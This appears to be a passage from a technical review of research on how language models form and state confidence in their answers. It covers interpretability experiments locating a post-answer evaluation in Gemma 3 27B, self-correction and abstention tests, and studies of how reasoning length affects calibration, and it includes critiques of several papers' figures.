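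A second-order observer has another reading, $X_{\text{conf}}$, which is only partly correlated with the first. Its confidence is

$$z = P(\text{choice is right} \mid X_{\text{conf}}, \text{choice})$$

The choice counts as evidence because the observer knows how often its choices are correct, which is 84% of the time in this example. Suppose the observer answers "right", and an independent second reading with the same noise comes out at −1.5. Based on that reading alone, the probability of rightward motion would be 5%. Taking the choice into account raises it to only 21%, so the observer concludes that its answer was probably wrong. If the two readings were equally noisy and perfectly correlated, they would never disagree, and the observer could not notice any errors.

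The second-order model predicts that people judge their accuracy better after responding than before. The experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found this pattern, and Kale's comparisons usually showed a small gain of the same kind in language models.

Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate model, in which the observer adds new evidence to the original reading after choosing, and the observer's confidence can again fall below 0.5. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, conclude that both confidence and error detection in people rely on processing after the decision. Noticing an error therefore shows that some processing followed the choice, but not that the evaluation was separate.

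In a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. Most questions have more than two possible answers, so even the most probable one may have a probability of only 0.3. A model that relied only on this signal could then report that its answer was probably wrong, although it could not prefer a different one. A better test for second-order confidence is whether the model's stated confidence contains information that its token probabilities lack.

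### Five ways to interfere with a confidence rating

A model could compute its confidence only when it reaches the confidence field, by looking back at the question and answer, or it could evaluate the answer earlier and store the result. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers, using trivia questions with answers of a few tokens.

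Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing the question, its earlier answer and a line break, the post-answer token. The prompt then told the model to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:". The model had to reply without reasoning. The researchers interfered with the hidden states in five ways.

The steering vector was the average state of 25 answers rated "Almost certain" minus the average state of 25 rated "No chance". Adding the vector at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflects stated confidence rather than correctness.

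Patching tests whether one state is enough to restore a behaviour. The answer's tokens were replaced with averages, which pushed confidence down to the lowest class, and the original state was then put back at a single position and layer. Restoring the state at the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

Noising tests whether a state is needed. Replacing the state at the line break with an average over many answers partly disrupted the ratings, but doing the same at the next token had no effect.

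Swapping a line-break state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered its rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence controlled for the disruption that inserting a state from any other answer would cause.

Attention blocking prevents one position from attending to another. With a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, and blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the colon's direct attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking a control position did.

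| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Colon before the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | strongest at layers 21–25 | strongest at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | peaks at layer 25 | rises sharply after layer 30 |
| Noising | peaks at layer 25 | rises after layer 30 |
| Swapping | peaks at layer 26 | peaks at later layers |
| Attention blocking | reads the answer at layers 22–28 | reads the line break at layers 30–36 |

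All five methods indicate the same path. Information moves from the answer's tokens to the line break in layers 21 to 28, then to the colon starting at about layer 30. The last layer turns it into a rating.

This is probably not the only path. With the full prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect. Stopping every token after the answer from attending to it changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break was allowed to attend to the answer. The line break can therefore pass on much of the information, but tokens in the instructions seem to attend to the answer too. Some of the evaluation may take place there, after the request for a confidence rating has begun. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't compute confidence on demand, but they tested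 this only at the final colon.

The prompt also began by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given before. This introduction could have led the model to evaluate the answer, even though it didn't mention confidence. A later experiment with Gemma left out any such introduction and used only the question and the words "Your answer:", and probes still detected an evaluation at the line break.

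### Different from token probabilities, but no more accurate

Two results suggest that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities. The first concerns the colon just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token. Kumaran and colleagues found that steering, patching and noising at this colon had no effect on the confidence rating. A probe there explained about 20% of the variance in verbal confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. (A probe that explains 100% of the variance predicts every rating exactly, while one that explains none does no better than always guessing the average.)

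Transformer architecture makes this result less surprising. Token probabilities are computed from the last layer's output, but attention only has access to the outputs of earlier layers, so the exact probabilities aren't available at later tokens. At the answer's own tokens, the model can also attend to the question and reassess how well the answer fits it. The null result shows that the rating doesn't need the state at the first colon, but later positions could still be using similar evidence.

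The second result is more direct. Kumaran and colleagues summarized each answer's token probabilities in six ways, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token. Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variance in verbal confidence. Adding the line-break state at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

Some of that 38% may play no part in producing the rating. Interventions at the line break worked best around layer 25, and the colon had received most of its information from the line break by layer 36. Probes also found confidence information at the token after the line break, where interventions had no effect. Still, six summaries of the token probabilities leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with a purely first-order account.

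In the same experiment, the model's verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the answer's mean token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. In a later experiment with the same model, the scores were 0.74 and 0.76. The stored evaluation contains different information from the token probabilities, but a developer with access to those probabilities gains no accuracy by replacing them with verbal confidence.

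### Asking the model to check its answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the evaluation helps Gemma 3 27B notice mistakes. The model first gave short answers to 7,227 trivia questions, with a confidence for each. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. In a third prompt, they added that verdict and asked the model what it believed the correct answer was.

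Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with 24% of all its answers. Approval was much less informative, since about 19% of the approved answers were wrong. As a two-level confidence score, the verdict has an AUROC of about 0.65, lower than that of verbal confidence or token probabilities.

The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. About a third of the changed answers became correct, whether Gemma had rejected or approved the original.

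Kumaran and colleagues argue that the improvement must come from the evaluation, because the model always chose its most probable token and the second attempt was therefore not just another random draw. But the first prompt forbade reasoning while the third did not, and the second answers often included some reasoning. Part of the gain may come from letting the model reason. Asking the original question again without the ban would separate the two explanations.

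The experimenters also showed Gemma wrong answers that GPT-4o had written, labelled as a candidate's answers. Gemma approved 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers in the same test. Bias towards its own answers could contribute to this difference, but the two sets of answers also covered different questions. Gemma's own errors all came from questions it failed, while GPT-4o's wrong answers covered every question, including the many where Gemma could easily reject a wrong answer because it knew the right one.

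### A probe that predicts the verdict

The experiment then tested how well each signal predicted what the model would do next. The probes used the hidden state at the line break, before the request to check the answer. The table gives AUROC.

| What the signal predicts | Token probabilities | Verbal confidence | Line-break state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict, all answers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
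| The verdict, wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed answer becomes right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The target in the first two rows is the model's own verdict, which approved most of its mistakes, so a score of 0.99 there is not evidence of nearly perfect self-knowledge. The verdict probe's output correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The probe shows that Gemma has largely settled its verdict by the line break, whether or not that verdict is correct.

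The second row does count against a first-order account. Among wrong answers, token probabilities barely predicted which ones the model would reject, while verbal confidence predicted this moderately well. Low token probability is therefore not the main reason Gemma rejects some of its errors.

Patching confirmed that the line-break state can affect the verdict. The measure of error detection was $d'$, which is zero when a model approves right and wrong answers equally often. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line-break state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89.

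However, noising the line break alone had no effect. Noising the last token of the answer at layer 27 reduced $d'$ to 0.82, and noising both positions reduced it to 0.31. The answer's last token therefore seems to hold much of the same information as the line break. The line break is a convenient place to read the evaluation because it isn't part of the answer, but the model can check its answer without using the line break.

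### Which errors the model can fix

A system that could predict which corrections will succeed could make a second attempt only when it is worthwhile. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, its stated confidence predicted which corrections succeeded barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52), while the line-break probe reached 0.614.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as information about whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. The result is statistically significant but weak. They also trained a classifier on the words and lengths of the questions and answers, and it predicted whether second answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.585. This classifier did not improve on predictions from the model's stated signals, and it may have been tested on a different set of answers. Still, the gap of only 0.03 suggests that any special self-knowledge adds little.

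The probe scored higher in other tests. It reached 0.68 for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.81 to 0.86 when the wrong answers came from GPT-4o. In the GPT-4o test, however, most corrections succeeded because Gemma could already answer the question, so the probe may mainly have detected which questions Gemma could answer.

Another test used MNLI, in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The probe reached 0.86 on the part of the data where the model often revised its answers. MNLI has only three labels, so a model that abandons a wrong one has two left to choose from.

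Probes for successful correction did not transfer between trivia and MNLI (AUROC 0.55 in one direction and 0.48 in the other), so they did not detect a general sign that an error is fixable. Probes for the verdict transferred well from MNLI to trivia (0.93) but poorly from trivia to MNLI (0.59).

This transfer result also weakens another argument in the paper. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict how reliably Gemma could answer a question over 20 attempts, and found that this probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the verdict probe's. They conclude that the verdict signal is not just a proxy for question difficulty. But the two verdict probes were also close to perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.13), and one still worked well on the other's task, so nearly perpendicular directions can evidently carry much of the same information. A regression supports their conclusion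 better, because the line-break probe improved predictions of the second answer's correctness even after accounting for how reliably the model could answer.

### When the model reasons first

Most of these experiments used short answers without reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the confidence interventions with a scale from 0 to 100, with Qwen2.5-7B, and with mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The line break usually mattered and the token after it did not. But on the multiple-choice questions, swapping states produced only a trend that was not statistically significant.

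The experiments also covered Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, which wrote a reasoning trace before answering each trivia question. The next prompt showed it the trace and the answer and asked for its confidence. Patching and swapping at the line break still affected the rating, but noising the line break did not. Probes found more information about the coming rating as the trace went on. At the trace's last token, before the final answer, they found about as much as at the line break.

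In a reasoning model, then, much of the evaluation may already exist when the final answer begins, which makes sense if the trace has already stated and discussed the answer. The line break still contains the evaluation, but the confidence field can apparently get the same information from the end of the trace.

The evidence from Magistral is limited because the model rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so the experimenters had to select unusual cases to get enough variation. The questions were also trivia, which rarely requires much reasoning. A long proof or programming task, where an error can occur hundreds of tokens before the end, would be a harder test of whether one token can hold a useful evaluation of the whole answer.

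### Answering or abstaining

If a model's confidence is more than something it writes on request, it should also affect what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 four-option factual questions. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model first had to choose an answer, then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

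The confidence computed from token probabilities in the first round predicted which questions the models would decline in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or wording. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% of the full set in the first round. This gain is small given that the model declined more than half the questions, so it was using its confidence rather inefficiently.

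Steering changed how often Gemma abstained, but this may not show that confidence drives abstention. Adding a "high confidence" direction to the model's hidden states reduced abstention from about 28% to 7.0%, and adding the opposite direction raised it to 66.5%. The experimenters had built the direction from cases where the model's best answer beat the abstain option by a large or a small margin, and they added it at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses between those options. The direction could therefore represent a preference for answering rather than a separate sense of confidence.

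A further analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. This result isn't conclusive, because the analysis measured the shift by the probabilities of the options themselves. A model that picks the most probable option will necessarily abstain less when the probability of abstaining falls.

After the first round, each model received its answer in a separate prompt and rated how likely that answer was to be correct. These verbal confidence ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probabilities and question difficulty, although they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. The models' decisions to abstain therefore seem to have something in common with their evaluations of finished answers, including some of the same errors.

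None of this shows that the state at the post-answer token controls abstention. A model decides whether to abstain before it writes an answer, and the experimenters probed and steered Gemma before it answered. Its state at that earlier position explained 39% of the variance in the later verbal ratings, about twice as much as at the matching position in the trivia experiment. The multiple-choice format may explain the difference, since it lets the model compare the candidate answers before choosing one.

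In a final test, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. They then estimated the threshold at which a model with 80% confidence would abstain half the time. For a model that followed the instruction exactly, that threshold would be 80%.

| Model | Abstained when free to choose | Threshold for abstaining half the time at 80% confidence |
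|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0% | 75.7% |

All three models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o and Gemma were much more cautious than the instruction required. "Confidence" here means rescaled token probabilities, so the models may have been comparing the threshold with a lower estimate of their own. The prompt's wording also mattered a great deal. The prompt written for GPT-4o produced almost no abstentions in Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, so the experimenters tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

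## Thinking time and the accuracy of stated confidence

In short trivia answers, a model's evaluation of its answer forms within a token or two. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its final answer, often about half of them after the answer has stopped changing. Researchers have reported both that this extra text makes the model's stated confidence more accurate and that it makes the model surer of its mistakes. Psychologists have studied how thinking time affects the accuracy of people's confidence, and one of their models helps here because it separates time spent before a choice from time spent after it.

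### Deciding first and judging afterwards

People make more mistakes when they decide quickly, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Drift-diffusion models explain it by treating a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. Suppose someone has to say whether dots on a screen are moving up or down. Let $X(t)$ be the evidence for the correct answer minus the evidence for the wrong one after time $t$:

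$$X(t) = vt + W(t)$$

The drift $v$ is the average evidence gained per unit of time, and $W(t)$ is random noise with variance $t$. The person answers correctly if $X$ reaches a threshold $a$ before it reaches $-a$, and wrongly otherwise. The share of correct answers and the average decision time are

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \bar{T} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

With a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the person is right 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. Raising the threshold to 2 increases accuracy to 88% and the average time to 3.05 units.

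In this model, a person chooses an option when the evidence for it reaches 1, so the evidence for the chosen option at that moment is the same whether the choice is right or wrong. If confidence depended only on the evidence at that moment, it would be the same for every answer and its AUROC would be 0.5. Raising the threshold would reduce errors but would not make the person better at recognizing them.

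Pleskac and Busemeyer (2007), in *A Dynamic and Stochastic Theory of Choice, Response Time, and Confidence*, extended the diffusion model to cover confidence as well, and published the full two-stage version in 2010. In the second stage, evidence keeps arriving for a time $\tau$ after the choice, and confidence depends on the total at the end. *dynConfiR*, a software package for fitting such models, gives a formula that, when the evidence starts from zero, reduces to

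$$c = R\,X(T+\tau)$$

where $T$ is the time of the choice and $R$ is 1 or −1 depending on which option the person chose.

Suppose evidence keeps accumulating for one unit of time (τ = 1) after a choice made at threshold 1, and drifts toward the correct answer at a rate of v = 0.5. If the choice was right, the evidence for it rises to an average of 1.5. If the choice was wrong, the new evidence counts against it and the average falls to 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so the two groups overlap, and the AUROC is $\Phi(v\sqrt{2\tau})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

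| Threshold | Time after the choice | Correct choices | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 4 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |

More time before the choice makes the answer more accurate, while continuing to gather evidence afterwards makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This later evidence can also reveal an error by pushing the total for the chosen option below zero. With a threshold of 1 and one further unit of time, the total falls below zero after 31% of wrong choices and 7% of right ones.

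The table assumes that every decision is equally hard. When difficulty varies, hard decisions tend to take longer and go wrong more often, so the time taken helps predict whether a decision is correct. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, argue that people's confidence depends on this time. Response time can affect confidence even without a second stage. *How Sure is the Driver* presents models of drivers deciding whether to turn across traffic. In one of them, the threshold falls as time passes, so a slow choice needs less evidence and comes with less confidence.

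### Experiments on people

The best evidence for a second stage comes from experiments that change what people can see after they choose. *Post choice information integration* (2015) reports three such experiments, in which the change affected how well confidence separated right choices from wrong ones. Because the participants had already chosen, the effect must come from processing after the choice. In the experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, people judged their accuracy better after responding than before, which also supports a second stage.

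*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* fitted both kinds of model to 15 patients who judged the direction of motion. Models that kept accumulating evidence after the choice fitted better for 13 of them. On average, the fitted model read out confidence 0.30 seconds after the choice, and patients with later readouts had higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.73). If the readout times came from fitting the same confidence ratings, that correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model would need a late readout to fit a patient with a high AUROC.

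Confidence reported at the same time as a choice may already reflect some evidence gathered after the decision. *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* points out that a person can keep accumulating evidence while planning and making the button press. People can also do this during any delay between the end of the stimulus and the signal to respond, and those who decide early have the most time to do so.

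Other researchers think that confidence can differ between choices without a second stage. In a race model, each option has its own running total, and the first to reach the threshold wins. If "up" wins at 1 while "down" is at 0.2, confidence is higher than if "down" is at 0.9. *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions* used such a model and compared its predictions with early brain signals of confidence. This account contradicts the claim that confidence at the moment of choice carries no information, but it allows for later evidence to improve that confidence. *Evidence or Confidence* objects more generally that most attempts to extend diffusion models to confidence have needed extra assumptions. The second stage is one of these, since the original model doesn't require evidence to keep arriving.

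### Confidence along the reasoning trace

Language models also trade speed for accuracy. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers*, stopped Qwen3-14B after a set number of reasoning tokens on 500 multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy rose from 50.4% with no reasoning to 60.0% by 512 tokens, 70.8% by 2,048 and 76.6% by 8,192.

The comparison with people is limited, however, because a person watching dots keeps receiving new evidence from the screen. A language model without search or other tools receives nothing new while it reasons, so more time helps only if there is something left for it to recall or work out.

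*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same families. Each model answered a question, reasoned about how confident it was, and then chose one of ten confidence levels. The paper reports that the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Its tables support only 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen also had a slightly worse expected calibration error on one set of mathematics questions. The tables also list identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six question sets. This is probably a copying error, so the count may include results from fewer than six reasoning models.

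A separate test avoids that problem by comparing Qwen3 with thinking switched off and on. With thinking on, the AUROC of its confidence on TriviaQA questions rose from 0.673 to 0.778 and the ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.079, while accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.2%.

To track confidence during reasoning, Yoon and colleagues cut the traces at every tenth of their length and made the models give an answer and a confidence at each cut. They used two factual question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, on which reasoning changes accuracy little. The reasoning models' stated confidence usually became steadily more accurate along the trace. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of their confidence rose by between 0.005 and 0.026 per tenth of the trace, while that of the ordinary models hardly changed.

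In one example, researchers asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, each time they interrupted it. Its confidence rose when its reasoning mentioned that he had created the council, fell when the reasoning mentioned Pericles, and rose again when the reasoning ruled Pericles out.

The same model's overall figures suggest that this is common. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 69.7% with no reasoning and 72.7% with the whole trace, so it could probably have given most of its final answers from the start. Its AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.782. The two-stage model would predict this pattern if most of the trace came after the choice.

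The starting figure may be artificially low, though, because R1-Distill-Qwen was trained to reason before answering, and an empty trace is unlike its training data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary model in the comparison, had an AUROC of 0.769 after its usual short reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement along the trace may therefore come from the input becoming more like the reasoning model's training data.

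### Which parts of the trace help

Yoon and colleagues next removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning traces and asked it again for an answer and a confidence. They dropped the final passage in which the model reasoned about its confidence, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the rest in one of two ways. One rewrite removed phrases of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". The other removed alternatives and backtracking and kept only the steps that supported the final answer.

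| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No phrases of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

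They conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most, since every score is worse without them than with the original trace. But GPT-4.1 received only the part of the trace before the reasoning about confidence, so the rewritten traces apparently lacked that reasoning too, and the fair comparison is with the second row. Compared with that row, removing alternatives and backtracking greatly increased ECE on both question sets, but AUROC fell by only 0.029 on TriviaQA and rose by 0.010 on NonambigQA. These parts of the trace mainly kept the model from being overconfident and did much less to help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

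Removing phrases of doubt made the model more overconfident but raised AUROC well above the original. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the model then using almost only two confidence levels on TriviaQA, 95% and 65%, which they think is an advantage under AUROC. But using fewer levels does not raise AUROC by itself, because it only turns some ordered pairs into ties. The two levels must have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original ratings did. Perhaps the phrases of doubt were mostly noise, or perhaps GPT-4.1, which did the rewriting and probably knew more of the answers, left more signs of doubt in the wrong traces. Repeating the test with a rewriting model that knows no more than the original would help decide between these explanations.

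Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this style of reasoning. Compared with a baseline that asked for confidence in a second turn, GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796, and Qwen2.5's from 0.714 to 0.784. Qwen2.5 had already reached 0.769 without the examples in the main experiment, which used a single turn, so its gain over its best result without them was small.

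Yoon and colleagues also tried to extend the reasoning by adding "Wait," to the end of the trace and letting the model continue, but this did not reliably make its stated confidence any more accurate. The model had already stopped on its own and may have had nothing useful left to recall.

### When longer thinking seems to hurt

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to guess the label from the statement alone. Lacombe and colleagues varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens it can spend on reasoning, from 0 to 24,576.

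The model's average guess was 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about how sure experts are that various substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without thinking to a peak of 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The test had only 300 statements, so the early gain of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance.

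A model that answers "very high" is guessing how sure the scientists were, not stating its own confidence, and it may be quite unsure of that guess. Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask the model how likely its guess was to be right. They found that thinking can bias a model toward overestimating scientific certainty, but this doesn't show that the model became worse at judging its own answers.

Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a search tool raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that the models lacked evidence rather than reasoning. However, the IPCC reports print the label right after each statement, so the model may simply have found the label by searching.

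In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for its confidence in its own answers to 47 trick questions. They used prompts that asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences of reasoning, a step-by-step solution, or a thorough check of several approaches. They report that expected calibration error (ECE) was highest with the two or three sentences of reasoning.

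| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Brief | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Thorough | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The ECE figures can't be right. ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall gap but not in ECE. When the model did no reasoning, ECE must have been at least 0.493.

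The results contradict the paper's title, since overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, roughly halved between no reasoning and thorough reasoning. The gap shrank because the model got more questions right, while its average confidence, calculated by adding accuracy to the gap, stayed between 95% and 99% in every condition. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence of better self-knowledge. The data are also limited, because only 42% of the replies, counting those from a larger model tested without reasoning, contained a usable answer and confidence.

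### Tasks with several solutions

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used tasks where the model had to find every solution. One task asked for all subsets of {18, 25, 16, 45, 48, 40, 38, 14, 22, 8} that add up to 62. There are five, including {14, 48} and {22, 40}. The study compared the model's stated confidence with its recall, the share of all solutions that it found. A model that lists only those two subsets and states 90% confidence has a recall of 40%, so it counts as overconfident by 50 percentage points.

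Longer reasoning reduced this overconfidence. On a timetabling task, models with short reasoning all had an ECE above 0.78. Their long-reasoning counterparts had lower ECEs, with OpenAI's o4-mini below 0.10. Two of the three pairs were different models, such as GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, so training may explain part of the difference. The third was Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. Guan and colleagues also cut long traces off at several checkpoints. Recall rose and confidence fell as the model did more checking, which fits the pattern Yoon and colleagues found on factual questions.

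The prompt asked for confidence "in the proposed answer", which is ambiguous. A model that lists two valid subsets could reasonably give 95% if it interprets this as confidence that those subsets are valid. The falling confidence may partly reflect a better grasp of what a complete answer requires. Asking separately whether each solution is valid and whether the list is complete would remove the ambiguity.

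### Lengths that models choose and lengths that researchers set

Much of the conflict comes from differences in design.

| Study | What determined the length | What the confidence was about | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Cuts in the model's own trace | Its answer to a factual question | Better ECE and AUROC |
| Lacombe and colleagues | A token budget | The certainty of experts | More overestimation, at least up to a few hundred tokens |
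| Hiremath and Hiremath | The prompt | Its answer to a trick question | Smaller gap, because accuracy rose |
| Guan and colleagues | Thinking mode, and cuts in the trace | Its list of solutions | Less overconfidence |

When a model chooses how long to think, the length of its reasoning reflects the difficulty of the question. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning traces on science questions had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. The drop in confidence was especially large for DeepSeek-R1. Expected calibration error (ECE) had no clear trend up to 10,000 tokens, so confidence fell about as much as accuracy. Beyond 10,000 tokens, ECE rose modestly in the smaller models.

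This correlation can arise even when thinking longer prevents mistakes. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model spends 500 tokens on each and gets 95% right. On the hard half, it spends 5,000 tokens on each and gets 50% right, but would get only 30% right if it stopped at 500. Trace length is still a useful confidence signal in this example, because ranking answers by length alone, with shorter traces counted as more confident, gives an AUROC of 0.78.

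If a researcher instead makes every trace 2,000 tokens long, length is unrelated to difficulty, and a model that uses the length of its own trace as a clue would be misled. A budget of a few hundred tokens may also end some traces before the model has finished checking, so the results may resemble those from forced answers more than those from long thought. Lacombe and colleagues saw the lowest accuracy in this range, but they didn't report whether the budget had cut traces short.

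The accuracy of a reasoning model's stated confidence also depends on whether it can solve the problem. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 73% right and had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B. Zeng and colleagues compared the same two models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where neither got more than 8% right. The reasoning model had the worse ECE there, 0.702 compared with 0.623, and both models had an AUROC of about 0.61.

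Across SimpleQA and a second factual set, the ordinary model declined to answer 2,492 times and the reasoning model only 76 times, so the two models answered different sets of questions. On the questions that both answered, the reasoning model's ECE was still worse, at 0.640 compared with 0.591. When a model doesn't know a fact, more thinking may only give it more chances to make a guess sound plausible.

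The choice of score can also change the conclusion. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, asking R1-Distill-Qwen for a plain number instead of one of ten levels raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.184, a larger change than most of the differences they attribute to reasoning, but its AUROC also rose slightly, from 0.782 to 0.806. Lacombe and colleagues, and Hiremath and Hiremath, report only average overconfidence or ECE, so their results don't show whether longer thinking helped the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

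### Stopping sooner or having a better answer

A model told to think less may finish with a correct answer sooner because it reaches the answer in fewer tokens, or because it stops while another run is still checking. Carlon and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing runs on the same question at the same number of tokens.

Carlon and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. When a low- or medium-effort run finished, its answer was 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than one forced from a high-effort run at the same length. When they compared all runs at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. They found no clear difference where both were still reasoning, so the advantage may not mean that lower-effort reasoning is more efficient. High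 effort could still be more accurate if the model had time to finish.

Instructing Qwen3-14B to be concise and give a usable answer early helped slightly more. Accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%, and the gain was 2.7 points among pairs where both runs were unfinished. Announcing a token limit shortened the traces by 12% to 17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same length.

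Carlon and colleagues used two measures to score the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Finished lower-effort runs had better Brier scores than high-effort runs stopped at the same length in seven of eight comparisons. The stopped high-effort runs had lower log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct option, in all eight. The results differ because log loss has no upper limit. It is 1.4 when the correct option has a probability of 0.25 and 9.2 when the probability is 0.0001. The correct option had a probability below 0.0001 in 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the stopped high-effort runs.

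Once a trace has reached a conclusion, the model gives that answer nearly all the probability, even when the answer is wrong. This supports the earlier suspicion that token probabilities at the answer are a poor measure of a reasoning model's doubts. Carlon and colleagues did not ask for stated confidence, which might have reflected more of the uncertainty expressed in the trace.

### Confidence around the commitment point

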